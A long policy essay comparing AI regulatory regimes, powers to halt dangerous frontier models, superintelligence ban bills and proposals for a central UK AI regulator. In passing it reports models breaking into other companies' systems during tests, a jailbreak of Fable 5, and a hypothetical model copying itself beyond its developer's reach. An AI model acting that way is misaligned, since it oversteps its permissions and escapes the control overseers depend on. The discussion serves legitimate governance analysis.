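South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, and the Ministry of Science and ICT administers most of it. Companies must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI, and take extra precautions with "high-impact" uses such as medical care and loan decisions. Developers of models above a compute threshold must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the model's life. The law resembles the EU's approach, but the maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A foreign developer would comply mainly to stay on good terms with the ministry, which also promotes the industry.

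China has no single AI law, and several agencies administer its rules. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, leads, but it issued the 2023 measures on generative AI jointly with six other bodies, including the ministries for industry and public security. A company whose public chatbot could influence opinion must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator. Under an official technical standard from 2024, companies should prepare at least 2,000 test questions and check that at least 90% of the answers in a sample are acceptable. Many of the questions concern political content. The measures exempt models that are developed but not offered to the public in mainland China, so they regulate what a chatbot may say much more strictly than the risk of a model escaping during a test. China's experience suggests that detailed duties can work without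 a single regulator, at least where one agency clearly leads.

### Arguments for and against the EU's model

Defenders of the EU's approach can contrast it with European data protection law, where authorities in 27 countries enforce one set of rules. Christoph notes that critics have accused some of these authorities of applying the rules inconsistently or with too few staff. A developer could hope to deal with the most lenient authority under that system, but under the AI Act every model provider is supervised by the Commission.

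The delays strengthen this argument to some extent. Enforcement for general-purpose models began on the planned date, while the rules that relied on national authorities fell behind schedule. But the national authorities had the harder task, because high-risk systems come from thousands of companies in many industries, while the few providers of the most advanced models already had safety teams. The Code of Practice for general-purpose models was also about two months late.

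Many companies object to the burden. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European businesses, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause covering both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. They got most of what they wanted for high-risk systems but nothing for general-purpose models. Frontier developers have a weaker case for relief, since most of the large ones had already promised to write frameworks and test their models, and can reuse much of that work in California and New York. A small company that must write a copyright policy and a training summary for a model few people use has a stronger case.

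Critics also object that the EU lets companies negotiate their own obligations. Developers took part in consultations on the Code, they can choose whether to sign it, and xAI was able to sign only one chapter. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve a code by a formal legal act. Defenders can reply that officials would have struggled to write good tests without the developers' knowledge, and that a company that refuses to sign has the same duties and must explain more about how it meets them. The second point holds only if the Office questions the companies that refused. If Meta faces no more scrutiny than Google, other companies will have little reason to stay in the Code when it becomes inconvenient.

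A central authority can also be a single point of failure. If the AI Office is too cautious or too busy, a national authority cannot take over supervising a model. The Office is part of the Commission, which also negotiates trade with the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law in July, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies, Soares reported. An independent regulator would at least not have to weigh a fine against a trade deal.

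Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations that urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. The Commission's record under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, suggests a slower pace. It opened proceedings against X within months of gaining its powers and soon investigated other platforms, but none of those cases led to a fine in the first year. Christoph argues that the investigations still changed how platforms behaved, because companies that had treated compliance as a formality saw the Commission ask detailed questions and publish preliminary findings.

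## The case for a legal power to block or halt a model

The European Commission can ask a developer to withdraw a dangerous model, and can fine it for refusing. The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois give officials no similar power. Suppose a developer reported that its new model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, and then released it with weak safeguards. Under SB 53, California could seek a fine if the company had broken its own safety framework, but it could not take the model off the market.

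Supporters of a halt power argue that a fine comes too late when the harm is irreversible. Disclosure laws also leave the final decision about a release to the company that will earn money from it. A halt power could help careful developers too, because a company that held back a risky model would know that the government could block a rival's.

Anthropic accepts much of this argument. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei considers transparency laws insufficient. He wants frontier models to go through rigorous testing, as cars, aircraft and drugs do, and releases to be "blocked or reversed" if the model fails. OpenAI had published a plan eight days earlier in which the outside evaluator could not block a release, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out.

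### Four ways to stop a model

A government can require every developer to get approval before training or releasing a frontier model. It can let a minister or regulator order a particular company to stop, or require officials to ask a judge for that order. It can also ban a class of AI system and prosecute anyone who builds one.

| Design | Who decides | What the evidence must establish | Who must provide it |
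|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | An agency, before training or release | The model meets a safety standard | The developer |
| Regulator's order | A minister or regulator | Reasonable grounds to believe that there is a serious risk | The official, although the company must usually obey first and challenge the order later |
| Court order | A judge | The model poses a risk of the kind that the law describes, normally on the balance of probabilities | The government |
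| Prohibition | The legislature sets the ban and a criminal court decides guilt | The defendant broke the ban, beyond reasonable doubt | The prosecution, unless the law presumes some of the facts |

The burden of proof matters a great deal because, as AISI warned Burnham, there is little good evidence about how to make much more capable systems safe. If developers had to prove that such a system was safe, an honest agency might have to reject every application, but if the government had to prove that it was dangerous, officials might be unable to stop it until someone was hurt.

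### Approval, and the comparison with medicines, aircraft and reactors

Members of Congress have proposed federal review more than once. The U.S. Senate's 2024 bill *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office* would have put a review office in the Commerce Department. In September 2025 Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would have the Department of Energy run an evaluation programme for advanced AI. Companies would have to take part or be fined at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Neither bill has become law.

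People who favour requiring approval for AI models often compare them with medicines. To sell a new drug in the United States, a company must convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and effective. The company runs trials, first on a few people and then on many more, and the FDA can withdraw approval later. Much of this would suit AI, because the developer has the information and money to test a model and could release it to a small group before everyone else.

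But a drug has a stated use, and a trial with several thousand patients gives a fair idea of how often it causes side effects. Testers have no similar way to estimate how often future attackers will get round a model's safeguards. In June 2026 the US government learned of a way round the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of the model's release. A drug trial also endangers mainly its volunteers, whereas models under test have broken into other companies' systems.

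Aircraft are a closer comparison in one respect, because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves a design that the manufacturer will copy many times. The manufacturer must show that the design meets detailed safety standards, and the FAA can ground every aircraft of that type if a fault appears later. Engineers have built up the good understanding of aircraft failures behind those standards over decades of accident investigations, but nobody yet understands neural networks that well.

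Aviation also shows how an approval agency can come to depend on the companies it regulates. The FAA lets some of the manufacturers' employees do certification work on its behalf because it doesn't have enough experts. It approved the Boeing 737 MAX under this system. Two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, before the FAA grounded the type in March 2019. Many other countries had already grounded it by then. An AI agency would probably find it even harder to hire enough experts.

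Nuclear licensing is the best precedent for controlling the training stage. A company needs permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to build a reactor as well as to run it, and an accident could harm neighbours who never agreed to the risk. The comparison is imperfect because engineers can estimate how often a pump or valve will fail, and a reactor stays where its owner built it. Nuclear licensing is also slow compared with the pace of AI releases. The company behind two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied for its licence in 2008 and received it in 2012, whereas Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026 and Mythos 5.1 less than three months later.

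All three agencies can compare an application with a standard for what counts as "safe enough," but an AI agency would have no such standard for the hardest questions. It could still base some approvals on things security engineers already know how to test. Before a large training run, for example, officials could check whether a developer had secured its computers against theft and cut its test environments off from the internet.

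Approval based on documents would be less reliable. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports compulsory risk reports but doubts that anyone could write requirements that a determined company could not game. He points out that Anthropic wrote one framework for SB 53 and kept its own separate policy.

### Orders from a minister or regulator

A regulator's order avoids most of the delay because it affects only models that raise concerns. The EU uses this design, and the House of Commons business committee wants a British regulator with a similar power. The most detailed British version is in the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft by the campaign group ControlAI that would also ban superintelligence.

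Under the draft, the Home Secretary could issue a suspension notice if they reasonably believed that a company had broken the law or was likely to, and that its work created a material risk of contributing to superintelligence. In an emergency, the Home Secretary could issue a direction even if the company had done nothing wrong, provided they reasonably believed that a dangerous capability in one of its models was approaching a level that threatened national security, and that the direction was necessary. The direction could last six months, and the Home Secretary could renew it by giving Parliament reasons. Anyone who disobeyed could go to prison for up to two years.

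No judge would have to approve any of this beforehand, though a company could ask a court to review it afterwards. The Home Secretary would have to consider whether something less restrictive would work, and the court could examine that.

The government has rejected the idea of a "kill switch" for AI, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. Britain could not switch off a model in Virginia, but it could order a company to stop running one in a British data centre or selling access to British customers, so the article goes too far in arguing that a kill switch would work only with international agreement. 10 Downing Street wants other countries to adopt guardrails that include people being able to tell when AI is going wrong and "step in". Ministers would need some legal power to do that at home.

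### What the US government did without a statute

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on the cybersecurity risks of frontier models. The order required officials to develop a classified process for deciding which models it covered, and a framework for developers to share those models with the government. Participation is voluntary for developers, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Those that take part can give the government secure access for up to 30 days before a wider release to trusted partners, according to Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*.

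Ten days later the government showed that it could stop a model anyway. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, the Miami Herald reported. The letter barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released that week. Officials were worried about a reported method of "jailbreaking" Fable 5, or getting round its safeguards. Anthropic cut off every user within hours and said it had no other way to comply, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic blocks most advanced AI models after US bars foreign use* (2026).

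The department used export controls, which Congress designed mainly to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign adversaries. Under these controls, sharing technology with a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) called the step unprecedented.

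This was in effect a regulator's order, but without the limits that a purpose-built law would probably have included. Commerce made the decision alone. No statute specified how dangerous a model must be before it could act, and Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the usual court review of agency decisions, although a company can still challenge one as unconstitutional. The facts were also disputed. Faegre Drinker records the counterargument that the vulnerabilities were minor, were already known, and could be found by other public models.

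A ban on foreign users was also poorly suited to the problem, because it would not stop an American who knew the same jailbreak. The ban blocked Americans in June only because Anthropic could not tell which of its customers were foreign.

The Institute for Law & AI argues that the government suddenly created a licensing system in practice, and that Congress urgently needs to pass a proper framework whether or not the decision was wise. The argument is strong even for people who dislike halt powers, because the US government already has such a power and Congress can decide whether to set a clear test for using it and give the courts a role.

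### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic was already working on an answer to that question. Two days before the letter arrived, Amodei had called for a power to block unsafe models, and Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) listed several ways to create one. In October, Politico reported that the company had been quietly showing members of Congress a draft bill. A Reuters summary of that report, carried by CNA, describes a system in which a judge makes the final decision.

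Developers would have outside evaluators periodically assess them and their frontier models. The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and the developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. Commerce could then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C. to suspend the model.

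The judge could do so only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Unless the bill set a different standard of proof, the government would normally have to show that these facts were more likely true than not.

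The numbers resemble those in California's definition of a catastrophic risk, but that definition doesn't require the risk to be imminent. Requiring imminence could exclude some of the worst cases. If one model had a 2% chance of helping someone start a pandemic that would kill a million people, and another was almost certain to contribute to an accident that would kill 60, the expected number of deaths would be 20,000 for the first and about 60 for the second. But a judge might stop only the second, considering the danger from the first too speculative.

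Anthropic's framework included an option that would partly solve this problem by letting a government agency act if a developer had skipped a required evaluation, hired an unqualified evaluator, or given the evaluator too little time or access. Officials can prove any of these without knowing how dangerous the model is. But according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of the listed kinds. A developer that gave its evaluator only two days with a new model might therefore pay a penalty and keep selling the model. Automated AI research, one of the main risks in the framework, is also missing from the bill's list as Politico and Baker Botts describe it.

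The draft would forbid any other federal department, agency or official to suspend a model's development, release or internal use. This would protect developers from conflicting orders. But if scientists at the Department of Energy found that a model could help build a biological weapon, they would have to persuade Commerce to go to court. Commerce also promotes American business, and nobody else could act if it refused.

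Anthropic has reasons of its own to want these limits, since the bill would regulate it and Commerce had cut off the company's newest models in June. In March, a federal court in California had temporarily blocked three other government actions against the company, taken after it publicly refused to drop certain restrictions on using its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance (Digital Policy Alert, *Northern District Court of California granted preliminary injunction in favour of Anthropic*, 2026).

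The company also seems to have influenced an earlier proposal. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)*, citing the news site Punchbowl, reports that disagreements with Anthropic put a bipartisan Senate bill on hold. Anthropic objected to giving Commerce an ongoing power to seek injunctions, but also pushed to require companies to disclose their risks publicly. The disclosure requirement would have burdened Anthropic itself, so self-interest does not fully explain its position. Requiring a judge's approval is a sensible safeguard whoever proposes it, but the narrow conditions for going to court deserve more suspicion because they favour every large developer.

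Amodei went further on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI systems improving themselves. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. A fixed wait is a kind of halt that nobody has to justify case by case. It would apply to both Anthropic and its American rivals, and give evaluators time to find a danger before a model helped build something more capable.

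### Banning superintelligence

Other legislators want to ban the most dangerous systems altogether. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026 under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new law (Stan, 2026, *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*). Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes the bill's definition of superintelligence, which covers an AI system that could seriously damage national security because it can defeat or evade the relevant authorities. In ControlAI's draft, those authorities are the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police.

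A ban that applied only once such a system existed would be useless, because by definition the police might not be able to enforce it. The draft therefore covers earlier steps. It names four "precursor skills": hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology, all without meaningful human direction. If a company's work materially improves one of these skills, a court must presume a substantial risk that the work could lead to superintelligence. The prosecution would still have to prove that the company had not given the risk due consideration, or had gone ahead when a reasonable developer would have stopped.

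Deliberately automating AI research would be a separate offence. Individuals could face life imprisonment, and companies a fine of £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. An employee who took part would have a defence only if they could show that they did not intend to, could not reasonably have known, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it.

The draft would affect much more than superintelligence. A company that trained a model like Mythos in Britain might be improving the model's ability to hack, so it would have to worry about prosecution even if nobody thought the model could defeat the army. According to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, AI models already write most of the code at major AI companies. The draft allows research in which a person approves each material stage in advance, but a company whose models ran hundreds of experiments overnight could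 easily fail to meet that condition.

More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Burnham to support the bill. The government declined, although *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that it was exploring narrower measures on national security. The bill's second reading, when MPs would first have debated its general idea, was due on 13 November. MPs probably did not reach it. Five days later, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) still described a forthcoming debate on a different MP's initiative as the first of its kind.

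In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar also want a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence. They announced their bill on 3 September (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). It would also pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. The threshold for the pause would be 10^25 training operations, according to Landes (2026), *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. After the pause, developers would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would enforce the rules. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could face what the bill calls a "corporate death penalty", according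 to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

The American definition is the weaker of the two. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks or could easily be modified to do so. A prosecutor could argue that today's best models already qualify. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids, so Congress would probably need a more precise definition.

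Both bills were in committee in November. The Democrats won both chambers in that month's elections, but the ban is still unlikely to pass. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* gives them 56 Senate seats and at least 250 in the House. A bill normally needs 60 votes to pass the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes 67 there and 290 in the House. Wiblin, who wants strong AI legislation, sees signs that majorities of that size might support narrower measures such as kill switches.

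Casar replied to Amodei's November essay by saying that blog posts were nice but laws were better, and that AI too powerful for humans to control must be banned. Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He thinks developers can build advanced AI safely and worries that authoritarian states would otherwise build it first. Some people in the industry disagree. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, said in a statement supporting the Sanders-Casar bill that the most likely result of the current path was an existential catastrophe, according to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times. If Scholz is right, no agency should ever approve such a system, and a ban is more honest than an approval process that nobody can pass. But a ban would give up large benefits if Amodei is right and careful testing could control the risk.

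### Mistakes and delay

Under any of these designs, officials could mistakenly approve a dangerous model or stop a harmless one. The June action may have been the second kind of mistake. It harmed safety as well as business, because people who were using Mythos 5 to find and fix security flaws lost access to it.

The best protection against a wrongful halt is to keep halts short and review them quickly. A developer can restart a hosted model after two weeks offline, having lost some revenue and annoyed some customers, but nobody can undo a pandemic that the model helped cause. This difference justifies letting the government order a halt on weaker evidence than it would need to extend one.

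An American federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within a day. The order normally lasts up to 14 days while both sides prepare their evidence. Anthropic's framework suggests a similar temporary measure for imminent risks, which would lapse if a court did not uphold it. A court order therefore need not take much longer than a minister's. Under Anthropic's draft bill, discovering the danger could take longer than getting the order, because the 72 hours begin only when an evaluator finishes an assessment.

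Requiring approval causes more delay because it holds up every model, including those that raise no concerns. The burden would be smaller if approval were required only for models clearly more capable than any already on the market.

### Political abuse and free speech

A government could also use a halt power to punish a company it disliked. Anthropic's dispute with officials over weapons and surveillance makes this a practical concern. If those officials could shut down Anthropic's main product on a reasonable belief that it was dangerous, they would have much more influence over what the company allowed its models to do.

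Requiring a judge's approval and limiting the power to a short list of harms are both useful safeguards. Anthropic's framework also requires the agency to hold equally capable models to the same standards. In June, this rule would have forced Commerce to explain why it had acted against Fable 5 if other public models could find the same vulnerabilities. A determined administration could still try to use some other law, but a clear statute would make it easier for a court to recognize this.

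In the United States, a developer could also claim that a halt violates the First Amendment. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, or stopping speech before it happens. A federal appeals court held in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999) that licensing rules for exporting encryption software were an unlawful prior restraint on a mathematician who wanted to publish his code. The court later withdrew that ruling in order to rehear the case, so it is not binding precedent, but another appeals court agreed in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code.

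It is less clear that the same protection covers a frontier model. People write source code partly for other people to read, but nobody can read the billions of numbers in a model's weights. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech. Courts also give the government more latitude to regulate what something does for reasons unrelated to the ideas it expresses. An order to stop a model because it can design a pathogen would fit that description much better than one based on the model's answers about an election.

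If courts treat models as speech, the design of the power will affect whether it survives a legal challenge. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the US Supreme Court ruled that a state film board could not simply make a distributor wait for permission. The board had to go to court promptly and prove that the film was unprotected. Anthropic's bill comes fairly close to this arrangement. A general approval requirement would be harder to defend because it puts the burden on the developer. Britain's Parliament has more freedom. Human rights law there allows proportionate limits on expression for national security, and courts can declare an Act incompatible with those rights but cannot strike it down.

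### Models that nobody can recall

None of these orders works well once a developer has published a model's weights, so for open models a halt power is useful only before publication. A law could require developers to give notice before publishing the weights of a very capable model, so that officials have time to test it and, if necessary, go to court. This would be a narrow form of approval, with the burden of proof still on the government.

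Critics of such checks worry that they would give a few companies and officials control over who may use the technology. The AI Daily Brief notes that an open Chinese model helped Hugging Face defend itself against OpenAI's agents in July, so restricting open models can also weaken defenders. It also cites a report that Amodei rejects a ban on open models and wants testing instead. Testing would do less harm than a ban, but one country's test could not stop a developer elsewhere from publishing a model.

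Hosted models are much easier to stop, as Anthropic demonstrated in June. But shutting out customers does not stop a company from running a model internally, and the models that broke into other organisations' systems in 2026 did so during tests. A halt power therefore has to cover internal use and training as well as sales. If a model copied itself to computers outside the company, a complete shutdown by its developer would not be enough. Officials would need to find the computers it was running on and get their owners to switch it off. ControlAI's draft prepares for part of this. It would require the largest suppliers of AI computing power to keep a register of their customers, and every supplier to report suspected offences.

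## The case for a central AI body, and the forms it could take

Whoever has the power to stop a dangerous model must be able to recognise one. Britain's sector regulators can give orders only within their own fields, and AISI can examine models but cannot give developers orders. Supporters of a central AI body hope to combine expertise with authority, but they disagree about how much of each it needs and whether one organisation should have both.

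Four British proposals show the range of possible forms. A bill by Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, would create an AI Authority that is mostly a coordinating body. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, the Joint Committee on Human Rights calls for a single AI regulator with powers in every sector. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants a regulator for high-risk development that is separate from AISI. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes making AISI itself the regulator.

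| Form | Main work | Powers over developers | Relation to sector regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating body | Align regulators, look for gaps, accredit auditors | Few, unless ministers add duties later | Helps them and checks that they deal with AI |
| Single AI regulator | Oversee AI in every sector and take complaints | Test, approve or prohibit systems; order withdrawal; punish | Overlaps with them, so they must agree who leads |
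| Frontier-only regulator | Enforce safety limits on the most capable models | Require outside checks; pause training; stop a release | Leaves most uses of AI to them |
| Testing institute with statutory powers | Examine models | From a right of access up to licensing and shutdown | Can supply them with technical evidence |

To compare these forms, suppose a developer updates its model, and the new version sometimes fills a gap in a long document with an invented number. A bank uses the model to answer questions about mortgages, and in one month 40 customers complain that it misquoted the charge for repaying early. A hospital uses the model to write up consultations, and doctors catch three notes with a dose that nobody prescribed. Neither organisation has much reason to suspect the model, since some complaints and errors are normal at any bank or hospital.

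At present the FCA could deal with the bank. If the hospital's software counted as a medical device, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) could deal with its supplier. But neither regulator could normally make the developer fix the model.

Financial regulators may have a way around this. The Treasury can designate a company as a "critical third party" if the financial system depends heavily on it, and the regulators can then supervise the services it provides to banks. A committee of MPs wanted the major AI and cloud providers designated by the end of 2026, and the Treasury expected to make its first decisions during the year, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). But designation would cover only the developer's services to the financial sector, so the hospital could keep using the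 faulty version.

### Lord Holmes's AI Authority

Holmes first introduced his Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in November 2023. In the text published by the UK Parliament, the first functions listed for the proposed AI Authority are much milder than the Bill's name suggests. The Authority would ensure that existing regulators took account of AI and that their approaches matched. It would also carry out a "gap analysis" of their responsibilities and coordinate a review of laws on subjects such as product safety, privacy and consumer protection.

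The 2025 version of the bill would also have the Authority monitor risks, support sandboxes and accredit independent auditors, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Act 2025 including establishment of AI Authority*. Ministers would have to make regulations requiring businesses that develop or use AI to appoint an AI officer and to let accredited auditors examine their systems. Those regulations could create offences and fines, so the strength of enforcement would depend on what ministers wrote later.

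Lord Young of Cookham, another Conservative, called the first bill "a heroic first shot" at AI legislation in a debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *1 Lord Young of Cookham debates involving the Department for Science, Innovation*. He described the bill as top-down regulation and the government's approach as bottom-up, and expected the two to converge. They were already fairly close, since the Authority would leave most decisions to the regulators it coordinated. Young thought the gap analysis was particularly important. Two years later the AI minister still had not seen one, so a legal duty to carry it out would be a clear improvement on DSIT's promise.

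In the bank and hospital example, the Authority might notice that two regulators had reported that the same model was producing made-up numbers. It could warn other users and ask the developer for an explanation. If the developer replied that its customers should check the model's output, the Authority could send an accredited auditor, assuming ministers had made the necessary regulations. It could not order the developer to withdraw the update.

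Holmes defended legislation in June 2026 by pointing to telecoms regulation, which he said had enabled a great British business (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The comparison supports a stronger body than the one in his bill. In 1984 Parliament created a telecoms regulator that could enforce the conditions of British Telecom's licence, and new competitors relied on that enforcement. They would have gained much less from an authority that only helped other regulators to agree.

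Holmes reintroduced the bill on 4 March 2025, and Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* lists no later stage. It lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in 2026. Holmes still wants a cross-sector law that sets out principles and outcomes, as he wrote in February in *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* (2026).

### A single regulator for every sector

The Joint Committee on Human Rights reported on 14 September 2026 that people affected by AI systems often do not know that one has influenced a decision, and that overlapping regulators leave them unsure where to complain. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* summarises the committee's reasons why existing law may not reach the developer. The Human Rights Act binds only public authorities, the Equality Act's rules on services cover dealings with the public but not those between businesses, and developers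 can use contracts to exclude their liability.

The committee proposes a single independent AI body. According to Mondaq, the body would test AI systems, approve high-risk uses in advance, and stop a launch or order a product's withdrawal if the risk was unacceptable. It would publish mandatory codes of practice and punish companies that broke them. It could also order a remedy in an individual case, so that a person would not need to pay for a court claim. This power would have helped the Uber Eats driver who was locked out of work by facial recognition software.

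Alex Sobel, the committee's chair, said the regulator needed "the teeth to ensure enforcement". Sobel had introduced the superintelligence bill six days before the report came out. The report also recommends banning the development of AI that could escape human control, but most of its proposals concern familiar problems such as biased decisions and the misuse of biometric data.

In the example, the mortgage customer and the hospital could both complain to the central regulator. The committee wants a public record of AI incidents, which would make it easier to connect their complaints, and the regulator could order the developer to repair or withdraw the update. The FCA would still be better placed to work out what the bank owed its customers. The law would have to specify which regulator led, because a company could otherwise face two investigations into one wrong answer.

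Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor, lawyers at the firm Brabners, warn in *AI & Human Rights* (2026) that a body covering every sector could impose the same approach on very different industries and lack specialist knowledge of them. They suggest that the body work closely with existing regulators and develop separate approaches for each sector. This would address most of their objection, but it would make the body more like a coordinator where a competent regulator already exists.

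The approval regime would be harder to run. High-risk systems could include recruitment software, benefit-fraud checks and police cameras, and the body would have to review each product before anyone could use it. Staff reviewing these applications would have less time to study the handful of frontier models on which many of the products are built. The committee wants lighter duties for low-risk systems, but that would reduce the workload only if the law defined high risk narrowly.

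Ministers had until 14 November to reply. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* says the deadline passed with no commitments. Some of the pressure comes from the governing party. One of its peers had asked in the June Lords debate, recorded in Westminster Brief's *AI Regulation Bill*, whether ministers accepted the case for an AI oversight body.

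### A regulator for the most dangerous development

*Guardrails for growth*, the business committee's report of November 2026, focuses more on what happens inside AI companies. Developers assured the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but they use different safety thresholds and decide for themselves whether their models meet them, according to a summary by the Society for Computers & Law (SCL). Former employees told MPs that commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and financial penalties could discourage staff from raising concerns.

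The committee lists ten gaps in Britain's safeguards. Four keep the government from learning about dangers. It has no legal right of access to models, nobody has to verify developers' safety claims independently, companies need not report incidents or near misses, and whistleblowers have too little protection. Three concern precautions. Britain has weak controls on training, testing and internal use, does not require independent scrutiny of high-risk systems before deployment, and has too few safeguards for models that nobody can recall after release. The other three are that officials cannot halt unsafe work, no one has defined which harms are unacceptable, and victims have inadequate routes to compensation.

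A regulator could close only some of these gaps. For instance, courts would still have to decide many compensation claims, and Parliament would need to change the liability rules they apply. The committee also wants ministers, rather than the regulator, to decide how much risk society should accept. AISI would give ministers technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits ministers set.

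This arrangement makes elected politicians responsible for a decision that affects everyone. Suppose AISI estimated that a model gave a novice a 1% chance of making a dangerous pathogen. Its scientists could defend the estimate, but they have no special authority to say whether 1% is acceptable. However, ministers might never set a limit, perhaps because any number would look either reckless or hostile to business. The law could give them a deadline and let the regulator apply a cautious interim rule until they set a limit.

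The regulator could require independent checks of a developer's claims, pause high-risk training, block or delay a release, and suspend a service. Its powers would apply both during and after development. Ritchie and colleagues also want a regulator for the most advanced AI development, but the committee's regulator could cover more systems, depending on which ones ministers designated as high-risk.

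In the example, the update could trigger a new assessment, because the committee wants one whenever a system's capabilities, safeguards or use change materially. That assessment might catch the invented numbers before they reached the bank or the hospital. But a regulator concerned mainly with cyberattacks and biological weapons might not test for them. It would then depend on the FCA and the MHRA to report the problem, and might decide that a mortgage error was outside its remit. A frontier-only regulator still needs some coordination with the other regulators, or nobody will be responsible for ordinary faults in a shared model.

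The committee sees safeguards as compatible with growth. It used OECD estimates to calculate that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. It also argued that businesses, especially small ones, would adopt AI more confidently if they could trust it.

### Should AISI become the regulator?

ControlAI's proposal would make AISI an independent regulator under DSIT. Developers would need a licence to train a model using more than 10^25 operations, and would have to show how they could shut down a system whose risk became unacceptable. Companies that built applications on a licensed model would need a separate licence, which AISI would grant automatically unless the application made the model significantly more capable.

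Data centres would need a licence if they could perform more than 10^17 operations a second, which takes about 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A data centre at this threshold, running constantly at full speed, would take more than three years to perform 10^25 operations, so the plan would cover many operators that could not train a frontier model quickly enough to be useful. ControlAI could reply that a developer might otherwise avoid the rules by splitting one training run among many small data centres.

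An AI Security Board would set the thresholds and could order a model or application to be shut down. AISI would also enforce several prohibitions, including one on AI systems that improve or develop other AI systems. Enforcing that prohibition literally would stop work that every leading developer now does.

This version of AISI could act against the faulty update, but its powers are poorly suited to this case. The bank's assistant and the hospital's software would probably get their licences automatically, since neither makes the model more capable. Once the fault appeared, the board could shut the model down, but that would cut off every user. Unless the board also had a lesser power, such as ordering the developer to restore the previous version, its only alternative would be to do nothing.

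The main argument against the plan is that AISI would lose the developers' trust. Its testers need the developers' help as well as a copy of the model. They learn faster if a company's engineers explain how the safeguards work, supply a version with the safeguards switched off, and describe the attacks that nearly succeeded. Parliament can require a company to hand over documents, but it would struggle to make engineers share concerns that nobody has written down.

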